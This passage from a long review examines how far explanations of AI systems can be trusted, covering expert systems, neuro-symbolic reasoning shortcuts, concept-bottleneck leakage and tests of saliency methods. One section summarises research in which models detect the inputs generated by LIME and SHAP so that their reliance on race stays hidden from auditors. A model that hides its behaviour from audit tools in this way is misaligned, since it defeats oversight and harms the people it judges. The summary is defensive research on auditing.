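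MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, only two more than the best faculty member, and Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The raters also disagreed. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight raters prescribed penicillin alone. The other four raters wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's advice unacceptable. An auditor who asked experts whether MYCIN's rules are right would therefore get different answers.

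The raters saw prescriptions without explanations, so the study supports the quality of the advice but does not test whether the traces helped anyone.

Clancey and Greg Cooper later used the same ten cases to test how much the exact certainty factors mattered. When they rounded every factor in the rules to the nearest multiple of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the treatment stayed the same in all ten. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often works against many organisms, which probably explains why the treatment changed less often than the list. It also means MYCIN could reach the right treatment through a trace that named different organisms.

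### What a rule leaves out

Clancey found a more basic limit when he tried to teach medical students MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), he describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help them. MYCIN answered every WHY by stating which rule needed the information and what goal that rule served. It had no record of why the rule itself was true.

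One of his examples is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule gives the age limit and the prohibition but not the reasoning that connects them. A trace that cites the rule shows the exact step the engine took, but a student reading it would not learn that the drug discolours children's teeth.

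Clancey points out that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug is withheld from children because it discolours their teeth could weigh that harm against an infection that no other available drug would cure. A doctor who knows only the rule cannot make this comparison, because they don't know whether the harm it prevents is cosmetic or life-threatening.

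The omission is hard to repair by asking the experts. When Clancey's group asked them to justify the rules they followed, physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. A causal explanation also has no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds, and Clancey argues that an explanation should stop when it reaches ideas the listener already has. Even a false justification can help people remember a rule. Medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biological research has since discredited the explanation, although the rule still works.

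Some conditions in MYCIN's rules had no medical role. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there so that the program would not ask whether children were alcoholics, on the assumption that they were not. But MYCIN printed it in the same form as the medical conditions, so a reader could easily mistake age for a risk factor. The order of conditions within a rule often reflected a doctor's strategy, such as establishing that there was meningitis before asking whether bacteria caused it, but MYCIN could not explain that strategy. The order of the rules themselves was arbitrary, because the engine tried them by number. A student who wanted to know why MYCIN had considered one disease before another might have looked for a medical reason where there was none.

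### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the rules

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) proposed a way to keep the missing reasons. Its test case was an MIT program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The program produced explanations by translating its code into English. If a patient had high blood calcium, it could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75, but not why high calcium called for a smaller dose. Swartout compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers can store ready-made explanations next to the code, but they may then change the code without updating the explanations.

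XPLAIN instead generates the advice program from medical knowledge and records how it did so. It starts from two collections written by people. The "domain model" contains causal facts. For example, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. The "domain principles" contain general methods, such as giving less of a drug to patients who have a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug.

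XPLAIN breaks the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning. For this it uses a general principle: if a patient has a condition that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, reduce the dose. It searches its causal facts for such conditions, finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes an instruction to check for each and reduce the dose. Because it stores the principle and facts behind each instruction, it can answer a doctor who asks why it needs the potassium level. It prints that low potassium and digitalis both increase the heart's tendency to generate its own beats, which may cause fibrillation, so it lowers the dose.

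Writing the reasons down also exposed an error. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and its trace accurately reported a reduction factor of 0.67. XPLAIN's principle also required the effect of the condition to at least add to the effect of the drug, and myxedema did not meet this requirement. Swartout found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should have accounted for myxedema when calculating excretion. A reviewer could have missed this error in the old trace, because the trace contained no claim about how myxedema affects the heart.

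XPLAIN could not explain the requirements attached to its principles, including the one that had exposed the myxedema error, and it covered major portions of the digitalis program but not all of it. People still supplied the causal facts, and a false one would have produced a bad instruction with a convincing medical justification. Clancey later made a related point about MYCIN. As a student he had labelled a printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows", but he came to think a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

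A formal language defines what the engine may conclude from a symbol, but users may understand the symbol differently. In Swartout's informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the digitalis program and asked questions aloud. When one of them had to enter whether the patient's kidney function was stable, they wondered whether "stable" included function that was steadily abnormal. It did, but the screen offered only "stable" and "unstable". The word "adequate" caused the same problem in MYCIN's question about an earlier dose. MYCIN's developers could add clarifications, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* admits that they could not guarantee that users and rule writers meant the same thing.

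### A cockpit assistant at Thales

The aerospace company Thales met different problems when it built a knowledge-based assistant for aircraft cockpits. The assistant is meant to detect, for example, that the destination airport has become unreachable, explain the causes to the crew and suggest other airports. *Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems* (De-Grancey and Audouy, 2023) describes its design and tests. Its knowledge is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field (classes) and the statements that hold about them (axioms). A separate set of facts describes the current flight, and HermiT, a general-purpose reasoning engine, draws the conclusions.

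Certification would require Thales to show that the ontology contains everything the assistant needs for its task and nothing more. The engineers therefore cut an existing aviation ontology from 1,177 classes and 34,576 axioms to 97 classes and 5,989 axioms. The longest chain from a general class to a specific one shrank from eight levels to five, which should make explanations simpler. Choosing what to keep took a high level of expertise in knowledge bases, which makes the result difficult for others to assess. Nearly 6,000 axioms are also far more than a person can keep in mind while judging whether one is missing.

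The assistant combines four tasks. The query task retrieves information that is only implicit in the facts. The consistency task checks whether the facts about the flight contradict the ontology. If they do, the explanation task describes the error to the crew, and the root-cause task looks for a way to correct it.

The engineers tested these tasks on flight situations they wrote by hand, with variations and deliberate errors added. The assistant always gave the expected output, and the same input always gave the same output. This supports the advocates' claim of determinism for the situations Thales tried. For the explanation task, the engineers measured how often the program produced the right explanation and whether the explanation stayed the same. They did not measure whether a crew under pressure would understand it.

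De-Grancey and Audouy acknowledge that hand-made tests cannot show how the assistant would behave in every situation. They knew of no tool that could generate contradictory situations automatically. They would prefer a formal proof for highly critical tasks.

Speed was a more immediate obstacle. The engineers ran each test at least 100 times against a limit of 1,000 milliseconds. The running time varied widely for every task except the query task, and some runs exceeded the limit. De-Grancey and Audouy call this unacceptable at present. They note that reasoning engines of this type struggle with ontologies of more than about 1,000 axioms, and theirs had almost six times that number even after the cuts. The determinism that supporters cite applies only to the answer, so a correct explanation could still arrive too late for a crew to use in making a decision.

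Nair Sheela, De Grancey and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid MKNF for Aeronautics Applications*, have since turned to a language that combines ontologies with if-then rules. They found that aeronautics applications need expressive features the language lacks, and proposed heuristics for adding them.

Combining an ontology with rules also affects what a trace must contain. An ontology treats an unstated fact as unknown, while rules in this language can treat it as false. A rule might count a runway as open unless there is a closure notice. To explain that conclusion fully, the trace must list the absence of a notice along with the facts that were present. If a notice existed but never reached the aircraft, an auditor could follow every step from the missing notice to the advice to land, even though the runway was closed.

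## Experiments on systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge

Doctors typed in many of the facts that MYCIN reasoned from. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network supplies such facts, so the rules may run exactly as written on inputs that do not mean what their names suggest.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the usual arrangement. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an image into probabilities for concepts, such as 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". An inference layer then applies the rules to these concepts. DeepProbLog, a widely studied system of this type, calculates the probability of an answer y for an image x as

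p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts c from which the rules derive y. Training adjusts the network to make the correct answers more probable. The training data usually contain only images and answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Since the formula adds up all the combinations that lead to the right answer, training has no reason to prefer the true one.

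Some designs use the rules only during training. The Semantic Loss method, for example, penalises the network for breaking the rules as it learns, but the trained network produces answers without applying them. A vendor who presented the rules as the explanation for such an answer would be describing steps the system never ran.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues call it a reasoning shortcut when a system's answers are accurate and obey the rules, but the system has linked its concepts to the wrong things in the input.

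Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from two examples. In the first, images of a 4 and a 5 have the answer 9. In the second, images of a 3 and a 2 have the answer 5. The network reads each image separately, and the only rule is that the answer is the sum. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets 9, and it can swap 2 and 3 in the same way. Marconato and colleagues give another case, in which the network reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The sums are still right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten pairs of readings fit the first example and six fit the second, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit both examples, and 59 of them are wrong.

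The mistake appears when the system is given a new pair. With both swaps, it reads a 4 and a 2 as 5 and 3 and answers 8 instead of 6. Two more training examples would have prevented this. An example in which two 5s add up to 10 forces the network to read a 5 as 5, and one in which a 5 and a 3 add up to 8 then forces it to read a 3 as 3. With those two digits fixed, the original examples force it to read 4 and 2 correctly as well.

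In the driving case, the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise may go. Swapping the two concepts leaves the correct action the same in all four possible situations. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa therefore makes no errors in training, even if the data include every situation, so extra examples don't help.

When this car stops for a pedestrian, its trace gives a red light as the reason. The trace correctly identifies the symbol that triggered the rule, but the developers chose the symbol's name, and the network activates it for people. Erasing the pedestrian from the image would show that the explanation is false, as erasing the shadow did for the emergency braking system. Marconato and colleagues also imagine someone reusing the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. The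 ambulance would then drive on when pedestrians were in the road.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) distinguishes such misread concepts from a second problem, in which a system satisfies its constraints without doing the intended task. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian always satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

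### How often shortcuts arose

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often trained systems pick up shortcuts. They used DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a method that turns rules into degrees of truth. The training data for their first two tasks contained every possible combination of concepts. For each method, they kept training models until 30 gave near-perfect answers.

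One task was to say whether an odd number of three bits were 1. All the near-perfect models had learned a shortcut, although they received the correct bits as input and only had to pass them on. In the other task, adding two digits, the share of near-perfect models that had learned a shortcut was 82.9% for Semantic Loss, 96.7% for DeepProbLog and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

The share fell to zero for every method when the design forced the network to process each concept separately. In the addition task, this works because the full training set also includes pairs of the same digit. If the same network reads both images and two 7s add up to 14, it has to read each 7 as 7.

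The next test removed that safeguard by training on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. Marconato and colleagues scored the results with F1, which penalises both false detections and missed ones and runs here from 0 to 100. The systems' sums scored between 85 and 99, depending on the method, but their identification of the individual digits scored below 1.

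They then tried three remedies. The first required the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, the second encouraged it to use all the concepts about equally often, and the third gave it labelled concepts. None was enough alone. All three together raised the concept score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks, but no combination raised the score for Semantic Loss above 61.5. In a separate test, systems that learned only sums had concept scores of about zero, while those that learned both sums and products of the same digits scored at least 98, because a wrong reading that preserves the sum usually changes the product.

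The BDD-OIA data set, which consists of frames from real driving scenes, was harder. It has 21 concepts and four possible actions, such as stopping or moving forward. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog for this task because it guarantees that the outputs obey the rules.

| Training of DeepProbLog on driving scenes | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
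| With encouragement to use all concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Training with concept labels improved the concepts by 21 points but made the actions about three points worse. A developer who chose the version with the best driving decisions would therefore have kept one with worse concepts. For some actions, the version trained without concept labels output the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene.

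Some of the remaining error has causes other than shortcuts. Even a network trained only to recognise the labelled concepts scored 60.3, so these concepts are hard to learn from this data set. Some of the labels are also wrong, especially those needed for turning left.

### What later remedies achieved

In 2024, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues released a set of test tasks, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, and called getting good concepts "a far-from-solved problem". The overview by Marconato and colleagues covers ten remedies for reasoning shortcuts. Researchers have tried only four of them, including labelled concepts, on the driving data, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts.

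Several of the remedies are hard to apply to a street scene. Reconstruction works for a digit on a blank background, but to reconstruct a pedestrian the network must first separate the person from the street. Experts can add a rule, such as that a light cannot be red and green at once. If the data show pedestrians at green lights, this rule stops the network from freely swapping red lights and pedestrians. However, someone must first notice the ambiguity, and nobody can add such a rule to arithmetic without changing what addition means. Labels can also leave gaps, because a flexible network may fit every labelled combination of concepts and misread the others.

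One way to reduce labelling is to give the network a single example of each concept. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) compare each new image with these examples and use the similarity to choose among the readings that fit the answer. On the test with even and odd digits, their method read 96% of digits correctly, against 27% for an earlier method without examples. On small Sudoku boards it reached 99%, against 32%. They did not test it on driving scenes, where a single picture can hardly represent every pedestrian.

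### Detecting shortcuts

An auditor who has labelled test images can compare the network's concepts with the true ones. Without labels, the auditor can train several networks and check whether they agree. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains five to ten concept extractors and pushes them towards different solutions. If one network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and another does the opposite, their average is uncertain about both concepts but still confident about green lights. Users can then see which parts of an explanation to distrust, though the method doesn't correct those parts. A single network's confidence doesn't show this, because it tends to be very high for badly learned concepts too. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

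In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) look for shortcuts before training. They give a logic solver the rules and the intended meaning of each concept, and the solver searches for other meanings that satisfy the same rules. If it finds none, the rules allow no shortcut of the type it searched for.

On BDD-OIA and a synthetic driving task, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 alternatives in about half a second. But Takemura and colleagues had given it only two to eight made-up samples per task, and a full training set might exclude many of these alternatives. The high count therefore shows only that those few samples do not determine what the concepts mean, although a count of zero would have been conclusive. Takemura and colleagues also wrote a repair program that fixes the meaning of one concept at a time until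 no alternative is left. For BDD-OIA, it added a constraint for each of the 21 concepts, which in effect meant specifying them all by hand. The program failed on the synthetic task.

The solver can identify which shortcuts are possible but not which of them a network will learn. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) used the rules to predict that shortcuts were likely for a product of zero but not for 48 other answers, then compared this prediction with trained models that do arithmetic on images of digits. All 94 observed shortcuts occurred at zero. If one digit is a 0, the network can misread the other as any digit and still get the right product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the shortcuts occurred at 7 instead.

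Chance explains part of this pattern. Random misreadings would also survive mainly where the product is zero, and Xu estimated that they would produce 6.2 such errors per model. The models made 9.4, so training added about 50% more. Xu also corrected a measure that Takemura and colleagues used in their analysis, which shows how many alternative meanings are only relabellings of each other. On one benchmark, applying the original measure directly left 91% of the pairs of alternatives unexplained, while the corrected measure left none.

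These tests cover digits and other small tasks with complete rules. For a car, an auditor would still need labelled road scenes.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, start from labelled concepts. To identify a bird, the network first predicts features such as wing colour and beak shape, and a simple final step calculates the species from those predictions. An expert who sees that the predicted wing colour is wrong can correct it and get a new answer.

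The explanation is complete only if the final step uses no information beyond the concepts. But the scores are decimal numbers, so they can also encode information other than the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a driving model might score "pedestrian" at 0.97 when the road is wet and at 0.93 when it is dry. A reader would take both scores to mean that a pedestrian is present, but the final step could use the difference to decide how early to brake. The explanation would then mention the pedestrian and omit the wet road.

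*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating these models, measures it for each concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is the amount of that uncertainty a variable removes. ĉᵢ is the model's score for the concept, and cᵢ* is the concept's true value. If knowing whether there is a pedestrian removes 30% of the uncertainty about the action, and the model's pedestrian score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15.

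*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage for four designs, each from a single training run. The standard model scored 0.052. Two designs with richer representations of each concept, CEM and ProbCBM, scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. An auditor who looked only at the leakage score would miss this and rate ECBM best.

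Such bypasses are common enough that *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats them as a direct route for leakage. Developers have a reason to keep them, because removing them can make the answers substantially worse. According to the same paper, accurate concept predictions do not guarantee a real bottleneck.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage with two interventions. The first retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that an image of a sparrow may carry the labels of a gull. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so if the model still answers well, its concept scores must carry other information. The second intervention replaces the model's concept scores with the true concepts. This should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a drop means the final step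 relied on something outside the concepts. The paper's new design showed no leakage in either test. An existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final step used information about the answer contained in the exact values of the scores.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) supports this with a mathematical result. It reports that a model with enough concepts can usually keep its classes separable even if every concept is a random direction in the network's internal representation. The number of concepts needed grows in proportion to the size of that representation. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore poor evidence that the model uses their meanings.

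Developers can round each score to yes or no before the final step, as "hard" concept bottlenecks do. This removes the small differences that carried information about the wet road in the example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rounding an ad hoc fix and notes that the chosen concepts limit accuracy. If the list leaves out wet roads, a strict bottleneck cannot take them into account.

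### Language models that write programs for a solver

Similar designs exist for text. In Faithful CoT (Lyu et al., 2023), a language model translates a question into a program, and a separate solver computes the answer from that program alone. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the solver reached the answer, while an ordinary chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

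The language model's translation of a question into a program has no such guarantee. Suppose a question says a patient weighs 70 kilograms, needs 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram each day, and takes it in two equal doses. The correct dose is 70 × 2 / 2 = 70 milligrams. If the language model overlooks the two doses and writes 70 × 2, the solver correctly calculates 140, but the dose is wrong. A nurse could catch this by comparing the short program with the question, which is an advantage over a network's activations. But the program does not show why the model left out the division, and a longer program with hundreds of conditions would be much harder to check.

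Logic-LM also passes a language model's translation to a solver. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Logic-LM improved results on logical reasoning tests by 39.2% over standard prompting. This is evidence that solvers help with accuracy, but it does not measure how often a correct answer came from a correct translation.

### Claims that hybrids are auditable

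Guo and colleagues present neuro-symbolic AI as a way to build "inherently auditable systems". They rate concept bottlenecks and DeepProbLog high for traceability, and say that in a design like the concept bottleneck an auditor can trace any error definitively to either the network or a rule. But they concede that the network remains opaque, and therefore rate the same design low for verification.

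The digit example supports part of this claim. When the system answers 8 for images of a 4 and a 2, its trace is "5 + 3 = 8". Comparing the trace with the images shows that the system misread the digits but added correctly. This would be impossible to see if a single network had output only the 8. The claim is strongest for systems like AlphaGeometry, where a language model only suggests steps and a symbolic engine must prove the result. A bad suggestion may prevent a proof but cannot make a false one valid, provided the problem was stated correctly.

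The experiments do not support a general rating of "high" for systems that read images. A system that relies on a shortcut can get every answer right in ordinary use, so no error prompts an audit. With leakage, an auditor may find no fault in the concepts or the final step, even though the error comes from the decimals of a score. Guo and colleagues themselves require explanations to be faithful, and a list of concept names is not faithful if the final step uses more than the concepts.

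DeepProbLog is rated highly because it can show the proof behind each answer. On the driving scenes, such proofs would have started from concepts that scored 39.4, and an auditor could have found this out only by checking the concepts against labelled images.

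## Experiments on explanations that score input features

Developers without concept labels can still use feature attributions, which work on almost any trained network. Researchers have devised several tests of whether the scores are faithful, but each test has flaws.

### How the methods calculate scores

The simplest method uses gradients. For an input image x and an output S(x), such as the score for "brake", it calculates ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. A saliency map is a heat map of these values.

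A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a sensor reading s gives a brake score of min(1, 2s), so the score reaches its maximum when s is 0.5. At s = 0.9 the gradient is 0, because a slightly different reading would leave the score at 1. Yet without any signal the score would be 0. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input:

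scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the sensor now scores 1. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions.

Grad-CAM produces coarser maps. A convolutional network, a common type for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called channels, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel in the last stack by its average gradient, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses a network whose last grids have 10 × 10 cells for an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

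LIME needs no access to the inside of a network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain a single decision by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near that input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by blanking out segments of an image, and runs the network on each. It then looks for the linear model g that minimises

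Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered copy x′, π(x′) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises models with many terms. The coefficients of g are the scores. If the braking network outputs 0.9 whenever the shadow is visible and 0.1 whenever it is not, LIME correctly gives the shadow 0.8 and the person 0. LIME does less well when inputs interact. With equal weight on all four combinations of readings, each sensor scores 0.5 in both the AND car and the OR car, so the scores do not distinguish the two cars.

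SHAP estimates the Shapley values described earlier. With 20 features, the exact formula covers more than a million subsets, so the software samples them. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, hides some of the features by replacing them with values from a background dataset and runs the model on the modified input. It then fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights from game theory that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

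### Randomising the network

A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heat maps after each step with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting heat maps with those from normally trained networks.

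Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

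After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in the Integrated Gradients map, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original ones. An engineer judging the map by eye could have taken it for a sensible explanation, even though the network had lost most of its training.

Failing this test is strong evidence against using a method to debug a network. Passing it proves little, because a map that turned the weights into meaningless scores would also change with the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) therefore treats the two tests as basic checks for heat maps on object detectors, which a car could use to detect pedestrians.

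The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another the shape, so the experimenter knows which object each heat map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, and their maps highlighted the object that determined the label. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a change in the map alone. But the objects were easy to tell apart, unlike a pedestrian's feet and the shadow that touches them.

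### Removing the highest-ranked features

Erasure can test a heat map too, but deleting pixels creates images unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

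Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and trains new networks on what is left. The more the accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. Under the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the useful features began to be removed.

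The experiments covered three collections of photographs, with between 10% and 90% of the pixels removed and five networks trained for each setting. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level. SmoothGrad, which averages the heat maps of several noisy copies of an image, did not beat the random ranking either. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat it by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more scattered and whose neighbours often contain nearly the same information.

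Although retraining solves one problem, it means that ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the heat map. Suppose the braking network relies on shadows and a heat map correctly highlights them. After the shadows are deleted, the retrained network can learn to recognise the people instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so ROAR gives the map a low score even though it is faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs and suggest looking for a sharp drop in accuracy as more pixels are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry a heat map is, so differences in score may partly reflect blurriness.

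### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

For medical images, an explanation can instead be compared with a radiologist's outline of the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven saliency methods this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), using ten findings, including fluid around the lungs and lung lesions. They counted a hit if the map's highest-scoring point lay inside the area that two radiologists had outlined. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark.

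Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. It did worse on small findings and on those with complex shapes, and for lung lesions the gap was 65.9%. For support devices, the highest point on its map fell in the right place only 36% of the time, although the network detected such devices very reliably. Either the map was wrong or the network recognised the devices from something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know which of these explains a poor match.

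The test therefore measures agreement with people more than faithfulness. If a network relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful heat map would highlight the corner and count as a miss. A program that always highlighted the middle of the lungs would score some hits without examining the network. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) applies this distinction to its own method, PACE, which locates findings on X-rays. To check faithfulness, the paper covers one patch at a time, records how the classifier's score changes, and compares those changes with PACE's map. It concludes that the map shows where a finding is, but not why the classifier predicted it.

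The same caution applies when agreement is high. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM's highest point matched the radiologists' outlines in 91% of cases, across 912 images. This is good evidence that the map finds tumours, but it does not show whether covering those regions would change the network's output.

### Hiding a known bias

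In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models to follow rules they chose, so they knew the correct explanations. One model used the COMPAS data on defendants and predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. They then made versions that still decided by race for most or all real defendants but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. For these versions, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP was wrong about the most important feature for 84% of them.

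SHAP was harder to fool. The version designed to fool SHAP also matched the openly biased model on only 91% of defendants, so concealing the bias changed some decisions. The experiment assumes a dishonest vendor and does not measure how often explanations of ordinary models fail. But a regulator cannot accept a vendor's LIME or SHAP report that shows no reliance on race as proof that the model does not use it. Counting decisions by race would have exposed this model's bias. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

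### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists how they use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One participant described a loan denial where one method scored a bankruptcy as favouring refusal and another scored it as favouring approval.

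To measure such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their simplest measure is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

A stricter measure also requires each shared feature to have the same rank. On news articles, with k = 11 words, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on this measure. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. Agreement looked better there on the simple measure, but the data set has only seven features and k was 5, so any two lists share at least three features and score at least 0.6.

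On photographs, the result depended on the size of the regions. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The sensor with a gradient of 0 and an Integrated Gradients score of 1 has two correct explanations, one about a small change in the reading and one about the absence of any signal. Methods that agree may share a fault, so agreement does not prove that they are right. In practice, disagreement is dangerous because users may choose an explanation without a good reason. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

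### Tests of current models

Later researchers have often gone back to removing features without retraining, which keeps the original network but brings back the problem of unfamiliar images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much it matters what replaces the removed features. Their network classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches from the most to the least important and averaged the network's confidence across the removals, so a lower number means a better ranking. They tried several replacements, including extreme black and white values that never occur in the scans. They also tried attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's calculation.

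| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods look about as good as chance with black patches, but clearly better than chance with attention masking, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the most principled option. The attention-masking result is one of the better ones for Grad-CAM, although it comes from one network that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that rankings in such tests depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

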